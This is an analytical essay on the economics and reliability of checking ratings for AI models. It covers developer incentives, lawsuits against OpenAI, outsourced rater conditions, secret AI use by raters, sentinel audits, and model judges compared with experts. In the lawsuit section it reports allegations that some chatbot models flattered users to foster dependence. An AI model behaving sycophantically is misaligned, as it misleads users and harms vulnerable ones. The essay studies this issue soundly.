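Wang and Huang also explain why checks can fall behind even when nobody has neglected them. A model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, can make mistakes in using each tool and in combining them. Ten tools can be paired in 45 ways, and 20 tools in 190. A developer that doubles its checking budget when it doubles the number of tools will therefore cover a smaller share of the possible mistakes.

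*How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, treats the rater as the worker. The developer can't see how carefully the rater works, so it inspects n of the rater's judgments and pays according to the result. The paper shows that if pay rises in proportion to the average result, the developer's loss from not seeing the rater's effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. With a simple pass-or-fail bonus, the loss shrinks more slowly as n grows.

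A developer has an honest reason to stop inspecting when further inspections would cost more than they save. Suppose each inspection costs $20, and the loss per rater is $5,000 with 20 inspections, $1,000 with 100, and $500 with 200. Going from 20 to 100 inspections costs $1,600 and saves $4,000, but going from 100 to 200 costs $2,000 and saves only $500. The combined cost of losses and inspections is lowest at about 71 inspections.

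The same calculation shows how much the incentive problem might matter. If users bore three-quarters of the loss and the developer a quarter, the developer would minimize its own total cost at about 35 inspections, half as many as it should do. Judging by its own costs, it would have stopped at the right point.

### Reasons to check well

Developers also have strong reasons to want good ratings, and they spend heavily on them. According to bianet, the vendor Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Vendors now recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists, who can catch mistakes that a generalist would miss. A developer that didn't care whether its ratings were right would have little reason to pay for such people. Still, developers mostly pay for ratings rather than for checks on them. One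 contractor also told bianet that an AI lab had sharply cut the time allowed for each task.

Revenue gives a developer a strong reason to check the ratings it trains on, but a much weaker reason to check a finished model. Each error that experts correct in the training ratings can make the model a little better, and the developer can sell the improvement. An expert review a week before launch gives the developer only reassurance if it finds nothing, and may make the developer miss its launch date if it finds a serious fault. Mercor's growth fits this pattern, as does Project Lily, whose contractors work to improve ChatGPT's answers. Neither shows how much developers spend on checks that could stop a launch.

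Business customers put some pressure on developers at the launch stage. A law firm that drafts letters with a chatbot will eventually notice wrong deadlines in them, and may be large enough to demand a refund or switch to a rival. But it will mainly notice faults that damage its own work. It has less reason to notice that the chatbot flatters its staff, and it can't see what the chatbot tells other users, such as a lonely teenager.

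Reputation matters more when a company is about to sell shares. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection just after it filed confidentially to go public. A scandal then could lower the price investors will pay. But investors also pay for growth. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, up from about $17 billion less than four years earlier. A fine of $100 million would be about 0.01 per cent of that valuation.

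Lawsuits come closest to making a developer pay for harm to users. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and they cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices.

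The claims are unproven. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that "no system is perfect" and that the company would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders.

In the earlier example, a successful lawsuit raises L, the developer's own loss from releasing a fault. If L rose from $5 million to $7 million, the expected gain from the check would rise from $50,000 to $150,000, and the developer would have a reason to buy it. In its June 2026 complaint, Florida also asks the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability would affect the person who can decide whether to delay a launch.

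Legal pressure has weaknesses too. Much of it comes from consumer protection law, which punishes companies for misleading the public. A company can reduce that risk by promising less instead of checking more. Lawsuits are also slow. Florida's includes claims about the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, two years before the suit.

Lawsuits may even discourage people from recording what they find. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the complaint quotes a senior researcher's email to the board and an admission by OpenAI's risk team that GPT-4o's safety testing had been "squeezed". The complaint also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If these claims are true, internal written warnings have become evidence against the company. A developer could respond by acting on such warnings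 sooner, or by having fewer people put them in writing.

### Telling an incentive problem from an innocent cause

A developer may do little checking for reasons other than bad incentives. More inspections may cost more than they save. The developer may have found a cheaper method that works as well, or its models may have gained tools faster than anyone could test them. Its evaluation team may not know that its raters share a bias. Developers would behave differently under each explanation, however.

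| What to look at | If the cause is innocent | If incentives are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which checks the developer cuts | Those that have stopped finding much | Those that could delay a launch, even if they still find faults |
| When it cuts them | When results level off or a better method arrives | When a launch date is close |
| Which results it rechecks | Surprising results, good or bad | Mostly bad results |
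| How it adopts a cheaper method | It compares the method with experts first and keeps sampling | It adopts the method without measuring the disagreement |

Rechecking only bad results can greatly increase a model's chance of passing, even if every rating is honest. Suppose the tutoring assistant's true score is exactly at the 5.5 threshold, so each round of ratings has a 50 per cent chance of producing a pass. If the team accepts every pass but repeats every fail once, the assistant will pass 75 per cent of the time.

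The most useful thing to know about a cheaper rating method is how often it disagrees with experts. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that fast development often forces teams to rely on cheap machine-made ratings despite the risk of substantial bias. That could be a sensible way to save money, but in the $100,000 example, the case for ordinary ratings depended on whether experts disagreed with them on more or less than about 9 per cent of items. A developer that has measured this rate can defend its choice. Without that measurement, a good result would be luck, even if the developer had good reasons to switch.

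None of these signs is conclusive alone. A team may cut a check just before launch because it had stopped finding problems, and a developer can honestly calculate diminishing returns while leaving out its users' losses. A change in who pays for the harm would provide better evidence. If a developer became liable for more of it and then expanded the checks that can stop a launch, even though no new method had appeared and experts had not become cheaper, its earlier level of checking was probably too low.

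## What do outsourcing and time limits do to raters' judgments?

One check on ratings is to let raters skip tasks they can't judge. In December 2024, Google took most of that right away from contractors who rate its Gemini models through GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi. The change became public because the news site TechCrunch saw the internal guidance.

### The skip rule

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that the old guideline told raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a prompt to "please skip this task". The new one said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," and told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it contained harmful content that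 required a signed consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could skip a niche cardiology question under the old rule but had to rate the answer under the new one.

One rater objected that "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". But skipped prompts may not always have reached someone better. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a rater with a PhD whose employer had recruited biology experts but now gave them the same work as everybody else. If no specialist picked up the skipped prompts, the old rule left Google with no ratings on some of its hardest questions, and a partial rating with a note would be an improvement.

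Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson also said the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters score only what they understand.

The point about style is fair, since a person with no medical training can see that an answer is badly organised or ignores half the question. The other points are weaker. Ratings that never enter training can still do damage if managers use them to choose between versions of a model. Aggregation removes random error, but lay raters who can't check a cardiology answer are likely to make the same errors because they rely on the same cues, such as a confident tone.

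Suppose Google compares a new version of Gemini with the old one on 1,000 prompts, of which 200 need a specialist. On the other 800, each version wins half the comparisons. On the specialist prompts, the new version writes better but makes more mistakes, so specialists prefer it only 40 per cent of the time, while lay raters prefer it 70 per cent. If specialists rate those 200 prompts, the new version wins 400 + 80 = 480 comparisons, or 48 per cent. If lay raters do, it wins 400 + 140 = 540, or 54 per cent.

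The notes could prevent this mistake. An analyst who separated the ratings with notes from the rest would see that the new version's whole lead came from prompts that raters couldn't judge. Google did not say whether anyone does this, and the rule's effect depends mostly on whether someone does. Google did point to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, but that benchmark checks answers against material supplied with the question, so it can't replace a cardiologist's judgment when a user asks about a symptom without supplying any material.

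The rule also relies on raters to recognise what they don't understand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Workers caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required a conceptual grasp of the rules, which were printed on the same screen, whereas random guessing would have caught half. The workers couldn't skip a figure or add a note, though, so some may have known that they were guessing.

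The current wording of Google's rule isn't public. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, describes only the 2024 change, and no later version of the rule seems to have leaked.

### From developer to rater and back

Google passed the new skip rule to GlobalLogic, which announced it to the raters. Many of those raters don't work for GlobalLogic directly. According to union records cited by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, GlobalLogic gets raters from at least seven subcontractors that act as staffing firms. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that raters who come through these firms earn about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the firms take their cut.

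Outsourcing lets a developer find people quickly. By the summer of 2023, GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week for Google's AI work. Its "super raters" usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, and working under a staffing contract does not in itself make them worse judges.

The problem is more likely to lie in what gets back to the developer. Scores return automatically, but a rater's doubts have to pass through a team lead, sometimes a staffing firm, and the vendor, each of which has some reason not to trouble the client. Bianet interviewed a contractor it called Victoria, who worked for a leading AI lab through a vendor. She said that team leads rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changing guidelines, and that some had set their profile status to "No DMs!"

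Raters may not know whose product they are judging. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for the vendor Outlier and its competitors. Outlier, whose parent company Scale AI counts Meta among its investors, hides clients and projects behind code names such as Cabbage Patch and forbids workers to discuss their guesses about them. This secrecy protects clients' plans, but raters who don't know what a product is for have to rely entirely on the guidelines. A curt answer, for example, may be right for a programming tool but wrong for a children's tutor.

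Developers may also never learn of disputes over ratings. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer with no business background had marked down work on business, the worker's own field. Managers discouraged appeals, which take time, and advised workers to raise their averages by doing more good tasks. Raising an average hides the problem, while an appeal might have shown the developer that the reviewer or the guideline was wrong.

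At GlobalLogic, raters also lost some of their chances to ask one another questions. In January 2025, union members sent colleagues a survey on pay and conditions through the company's social channels. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. Fraizer reports that content moderators were later forbidden to ask each other too many questions, although the company expected them to be 97 per cent accurate. Most of Fraizer's sources are union organisers, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Stopping raters from conferring on individual items can be justified, because people who copy one another agree more closely without being more accurate, but that reason doesn't apply to questions about what a guideline means.

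The 97 per cent target is odd, given that the experts in GDPval agreed on only 71 per cent of comparisons. A rater can match a reference answer 97 per cent of the time only if nearly all the checked items are clear-cut, or if the rater has learned to predict what the checker will say. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the guidance documents for meeting the target didn't cover the range of AI responses they had to rate.

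When working conditions cause problems, each company can say another is responsible. Google told Fraizer that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet". *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a similar case in Kenya, where the outsourcing firm Sama laid off more than 1,000 people after Meta ended a contract. Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law. Yet a Sama worker told Arends that Meta's software had tracked everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. If so, Meta had a detailed record of how fast people worked without accepting responsibility for their conditions.

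These arguments are about employment law, but the same gap affects ratings. Suppose five minutes is too short for a task. The rater knows this, but the vendor has promised the developer a price and a speed, and the developer sees only that the ratings arrived on time. Arends cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work, so there are many places where news of such a problem can stop before it reaches the developer.

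### Pace and job security

Google's raters were complaining about speed before Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports on a 2023 Bloomberg investigation into people who rated Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, through Appen and Accenture. They described reviewing answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers from 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 per cent escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least once in a while, and a third did so frequently every week.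 Skipping and escalating could distort results even if every completed rating were perfect, because long and difficult answers would drop out more often than short ones and the average would be weighted towards easier tasks.

The survey has serious limits. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, and the union is trying to organise the same workforce. The report also says that 87 per cent of respondents "regularly" got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but that figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37 per cent who said "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. 46 per cent said this happened several times a week or more.

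A time limit might change a rating because careful raters can lose pay by working past it, which is clearer from the interviews than from the percentages. A worker at the vendor Telus said they had five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. Other Telus workers earned $14 an hour. At that rate, a rater would earn about $1.17 for the five minutes, and spending ten minutes on the task would reduce their pay to $7 an hour. Outlier's terms were harsher, according to contractors who spoke to AlgorithmWatch. They could continue at a reduced rate after the allotted time, but on some projects they got nothing at all if they also missed the second deadline.

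Pressure on vendors adds to the pressure on raters. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of all rating projects for Google said, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that they hadn't yet secured the project. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member, said in an interview that the company told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, so that they could finish in five minutes. If raters followed that advice while judging Gemini's answers, they were checking the model against itself and would have missed an error that Gemini repeated.

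*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a rough idea of whether five minutes is too short. Seven people compared pairs of 450-word machine-written stories on six qualities, and the median comparison took 5.2 minutes. Five minutes is therefore about enough to read and score two short texts, with no time to look anything up. But one person's median was 108 seconds and the slowest person's was 418, so a five-minute limit would have cut the slowest person off on more than half the pairs. Speed wasn't a good sign of carelessness either. The researchers defended the work of one fast participant, a professional reader, whose pace stayed steady and whose removal changed the result about as much as removing much slower people did.

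In the newest account, from October 2026, Victoria told Bianet that after the client cut the time for each task, contractors got no pay for tasks that ran over, and the project's workforce tripled. She said new tasks disappeared within seconds, and her work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. This is the least precise of the accounts, because she gave no task times in minutes and described only her own experience on one unnamed project.

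Raters can also lose their jobs quickly. GlobalLogic went from about 1,800 raters in January 2025 to about 1,400 by May. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* cites a WIRED report, based on accounts from dismissed and current workers, that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products then lost their jobs over about two months. In HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), workers allege that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests about pay and conditions, though a vendor may also cut staff because a client needs fewer of them.

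Dismissals remove people who have learned the job. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), raters who checked whether sources supported machine-written text got faster with experience, and the quality of their ratings of summaries improved. Workers in the union survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year.

Fear may also keep the remaining raters quiet. Fortune (2025) reports a legal complaint that GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead, for raising pay issues, and that this had a chilling effect on his colleagues. The complaint concerns the right to discuss pay, so raters who are afraid to mention their wages may still be willing to report a bad guideline. Nobody has counted how many such reports stopped.

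### Experiments on pay, time and accuracy

Workers' accounts are good evidence that many raters feel rushed, but we can't tell from them how many extra mistakes raters make as a result, because nobody compared the rushed ratings with correct answers. No developer or vendor appears to have published its raters' accuracy before and after a cut in task times. Experiments on other kinds of work give some idea of what to expect.

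*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) comes closest to a direct test of time limits. In early rounds, judges had 60 seconds to answer a question about a passage. Several judges who also had to read arguments for the possible answers complained that this was too short, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the next round's questions. Accuracy rose with the longer limit, but it rose most among judges who had no arguments to read, not in the group the complaints came from. Raters' complaints about time may therefore be an unreliable guide to how much accuracy they lose.

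There is less evidence on fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled seven batches of text. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. For two of them, long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell fastest. This looks like inattentive labelling, but three people are too few to say how common it is.

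More researchers have tested pay. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) asked 307 people to sort 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get in. Some had detailed rules about steps, ramps and handrails, some had incomplete rules, and some had only the general standard that a wheelchair user should need no help. Half could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

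| | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 points and took 15 per cent more time, while the bonus raised it by 2 points and took 27 per cent more. If raters comparing two models had the same accuracies, clear rules would halve the number of ratings the developer needed. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because one of the researchers had used those same rules to decide the correct answers. People given only the general standard could not have known that a ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier. But raters who work from vague guidelines are in the same position, and 86 per cent of the workers in the union survey said the metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing were somewhat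 or very unclear.

Other results on pay conflict. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance at a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 workers to four pay schemes for a spot-the-difference task and found that simply paying more produced better work. The size of the bonus, the odds of winning it, or the tasks themselves may explain the contrast. Workers can find more differences between two pictures by looking longer, but a bonus won't give them expertise they lack, such as knowledge of emissions accounting rules or cardiology.

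Crowd workers think that pay can be too high as well as too low. In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), one worker wrote that very high rates make people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. Workers on Victoria's project, where tasks vanished in seconds, raced in the same way. Better hourly pay might not slow workers down if there is too little work for everyone.

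A developer can have a sound reason to shorten tasks. Suppose raters are right 80 per cent of the time with ten minutes per task and 75 per cent of the time with five. By the formula for random error given earlier, the developer needs 1.44 times as many five-minute ratings for the same precision. Each costs half as much, so the evaluation costs 28 per cent less. Halving the time would save money as long as accuracy stayed above about 71 per cent.

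The saving is real only if the extra mistakes are random, but haste may push raters' mistakes in one direction. Beck and colleagues found a hint of this when they required half of their workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68 per cent against 66. The extra effort mainly shifted their mistakes towards approving wrong figures. A rater who has to explain or escalate every fault before a timer runs out has a similar incentive to approve, though nobody has shown that chatbot raters act on it.

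A vendor could cheaply test how time limits affect raters' judgments by giving a random half of its raters twice as long per task and having experts re-rate a sample from each group. Telus already scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks, so it could at least compare scores before and after a cut in task times, though those scores may measure little beyond inattention.

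## What happens when an AI does the rating?

A rater who is short of time can paste two answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. OpenAI's projects forbid this, so contractors who do it have to hide it, and the developer believes it has bought human judgment. A developer can also openly replace its raters with a model judge, an AI model that scores or compares outputs. The verdicts may be identical to the ones contractors copy, and may even come from the same model, but the developer knows where they come from and can test them.

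### Contractors who secretly use AI

In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors had lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors, and Cox interviewed three. Two knew of dismissals, and one called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what looked like a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, the vendor two of Cox's sources worked for, said its contracts forbid using language models on projects. It also said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

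The dismissals are evidence of both cheating and enforcement. If a project has never dismissed anyone, its contractors might all be honest, or nobody might be checking. We can't tell from the dismissals how common AI use is, because neither Mercor nor the contractors gave a count.

An internal guide forbids the reviewers who look for AI use from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They mustn't tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The ban on detectors is sensible, as *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that detectors do much worse on paraphrased text.

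Reviewers who judge by eye also make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 60 per cent of them but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the rest. They will suspect 600 contractors who used AI and 450 who did not. (These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones.) Reviewers are also more likely to catch AI-written comments than AI-made ratings, because a numerical score has no writing style to examine. A contractor who asks a chatbot for the score but writes the comment by hand leaves little evidence except how quickly they finished.

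A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about another way of cheating, by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This person doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. If one rater in 100 always picks the worse answer and the rest are right 80 per cent of the time, the developer needs only about 6 per cent more ratings for the same confidence.

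Secret AI use can do more damage, even if the AI is as accurate as the raters, because everyone who asks the same chatbot makes the same mistakes. If two of the three raters on a task ask the same chatbot, the majority verdict is the chatbot's, and is right only as often as the chatbot is. Those two raters would also look like the best on the project by the usual checks, because they would agree perfectly with each other, give mostly consistent answers on repeat ratings and pass most planted items.

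Researchers who use crowdwork sites met the problem earlier. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used AI to produce text, and a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34 per cent of participants on one site admitted using it for open-ended questions. In their own survey, which ran until March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI use. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers may be missing it. Nine of the 155 people whose responses they analysed said they had used AI for parts of the survey.

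All these figures are for written answers. Picking one of two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters may be less tempted to use AI, but those who do are harder to catch.

### Incentive collapse

A developer could try to make careful work pay better than copying. Suppose a rater can copy an AI's verdict at no cost and be right with probability a, or can work carefully at a cost of c and be right with probability h. If the developer pays a bonus B for each correct judgment, careful work earns the rater an extra B(h − a) on average. The rater will therefore work carefully only if the bonus is at least

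c / (h − a).

With c at $2 and h at 0.95, the bonus rises steeply as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | Smallest bonus that works | Average payout per judgment | Payout for copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $8 | $7.60 | $5.60 |
| 90% | $40 | $38 | $36 |
| 94% | $200 | $190 | $188 |

In the last row, the developer pays $190 to get $2 of work.

For most ratings, a developer with a 94 per cent accurate AI hardly needs the human rater. Careful work by the rater adds one percentage point of accuracy and costs $2, so it is worth doing only if a correct judgment is worth more than $200. But the developer has to pay $190 in accuracy bonuses to get that point, so it will pay only if a correct judgment is worth more than $19,000. If the value is between $200 and $19,000, the developer won't use accuracy bonuses to buy careful work, even though the work is worth more than it costs. Few ordinary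 comparisons are worth $200, but a judgment on whether a model gives dangerous medical advice could be.

Bastani and Cachon described this problem in 2025 for certain simple payment schemes. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, an AI suggests an answer that is wrong with probability p, and the rater chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. More effort costs more, at an increasing rate, and it raises the chance q(e) that the rater catches an AI error. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the rater misses it, so its accuracy is

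1 − p(1 − q(e)).

A rater's effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Yin and colleagues show that the necessary pay also grows under more elaborate rules, as long as pay depends only on accuracy. For raters who value every dollar equally, it grows at least as fast as log(1/p). When p falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the first bound rises tenfold and the second only doubles. A good enough payment rule could therefore make the collapse much slower than in the table, though both bounds are minimums and the real cost may be higher.

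Randomly chosen planted items don't solve the problem either. An AI that is right on 94 per cent of tasks will be right on about 94 per cent of these items too, so a rater who copies its answers will pass nearly all of them.

### Sentinel audits

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant "sentinel" tasks, on which the AI's suggestion is wrong, and pay raters a bonus for each one they get right. Raters can't tell in advance which tasks are sentinels, so they have a financial incentive to check them all. The strength of this incentive depends on how common sentinels are and how large the bonus is, not on the AI's usual accuracy.

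In their simplest example, effort e equals the chance of catching an error and costs the rater e²/2, so full effort on a task costs 50 cents if the units are dollars. The rater chooses an effort of ρb, where ρ is the share of tasks that are sentinels and b is the bonus. If one task in ten is a sentinel and the bonus is $8, effort is 0.8 and the developer pays an average of 64 cents in bonuses per task. If the developer instead offered a bonus for every correct answer, it would have to offer $8 per answer to get the same effort when the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, and $80 when it errs 1 per cent.

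A developer can make sentinels by inserting a plausible mistake into the AI's suggestion, or by reusing old suggestions that people had corrected. Reused suggestions are harder for raters to spot because the mistakes are real. Raters have less incentive to put effort into the other tasks if they suspect which ones are sentinels, and none if they know for certain.

The remedy suits secret AI use less well than the paper's setting, in which the developer supplies the AI and controls what it suggests. OpenAI can't insert mistakes into the answers a contractor gets from a private chatbot account. Yin and colleagues' fallback is to collect tasks that the AI gets wrong, but this changes the mix of tasks, and a contractor may use a different AI. Sentinels need a known right answer, which many comparisons of tone or tact don't have. The model also assumes that raters know the odds and weigh only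 money against effort, so it leaves out pride in the work.

Yin and colleagues tested their method on real datasets, including a survey of American voters and measurements of proteins, but they simulated the workers, so the experiments don't show how real raters would respond. The full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, reached the same margin of error for about 80 per cent less money on the survey data and about 70 per cent less on the protein data. It still beat the alternatives when the simulated workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort.

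The theorem doesn't apply to the threat of dismissal, because dismissal depends on whether a rater seems to have used AI, not on accuracy. Suppose copying saves a contractor $2 of effort per task and dismissal would cost $1,000 in future earnings. Copying stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 0.2 per cent per task. Even unreliable reviewers might catch copying that often. But the threat is weaker for a contractor with as little work left as Victoria, who has much less to lose.

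### How a model judge works

A developer that uses a model judge sends it the user's request, one or more answers, the criteria and the format for the verdict. The judge returns a score or a choice, usually with reasons. The developer can use a general-purpose model with written instructions, or train a model on examples that people have rated.

The main attraction of AI judges is their low cost. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a cheap judge cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison and an expensive one about 1.5 cents, so 10,000 comparisons would cost about $10 to $150. Crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* nominally cost $40.98 per 100 items, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable items. At that price, 10,000 judgments would cost more than $9,000. AI judges are also fast, whereas each expert comparison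 in OpenAI's GDPval took over an hour.

Model judges also make evaluations easier to repeat. A developer can use the same judge to rate last year's answers and this year's, as long as it keeps the same version and instructions, whereas a new panel of human raters brings new opinions.

Google may be moving toward automatic rating. WIRED's report on the dismissals at GlobalLogic said internal documents suggested that the company was using its raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically and replace them. If the training data came from raters who had five minutes per task and couldn't skip questions outside their field, the system would probably learn their mistakes too. Google does not appear to have published how often the system agrees with experts.

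### Agreement with experts

The usual test of a model judge is whether it agrees with experts as often as experts agree with one another. By this standard, the best judges do well on some tasks and badly on others. The table combines results from three studies. *GDPval* tested a purpose-built grader on work from many occupations. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts decide whether answers to professional questions met each item on a checklist. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with physicians on five sets of medical cases. The table includes three of those sets.

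| What they judged | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Work from 44 occupations | 66% | 71% |
| Professional questions (kappa) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Emergency cases, best judge | 91% | 88% |
| Treatment decisions, best judge | 84% | 95% |
| Difficult diagnoses, best judge | 68% | 67% |
| Difficult diagnoses, worst judge | 28% | 67% |

The last two rows cover the same answers, scored with the same guide. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with them less than a third of the time. No model matched physicians on all five sets, so a developer can't choose one model as the judge for every evaluation.

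Model judges look better when compared with crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 crowdworkers did text-labelling tasks from published papers. Agreement between models and the papers' human coders closely followed agreement among the coders. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often, on both easy and hard tasks.

An AI judge can agree with an expert on most items and still miss the errors that matter most. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse microscope images, the AI judge agreed with an expert on 87 per cent of all checklist items and 97 per cent of the most critical ones. But the expert marked only 8 of the 221 critical items as failed, and the judge caught only 4 of those. A judge that passed every item would have missed all 8 and still agreed with the expert on 96 per cent of the critical items.

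AI judges also tend to give higher scores than people do. The judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored answers an average of 6.4 percentage points higher than human graders did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and tested whether chatbots noticed the gap. Four model judges rated 66 to 84 per cent of a sample of 50 answers as appropriate, while one independent clinician rated 52 per cent as appropriate and another 70 per cent. All four judges were therefore more lenient than the stricter clinician, but not all were more lenient than the other. As with crowd raters, this leniency matters most when a model has to reach a fixed pass mark.

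AI judges did worse in the largest recent comparison with specialists, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems, and three AI models then judged the same pairs. The judges and physicians generally agreed on the best system but differed on the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, the judges' average match with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three judges gave −0.07.

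A jury of AI raters helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones tend to make the same errors, even when different companies built them.

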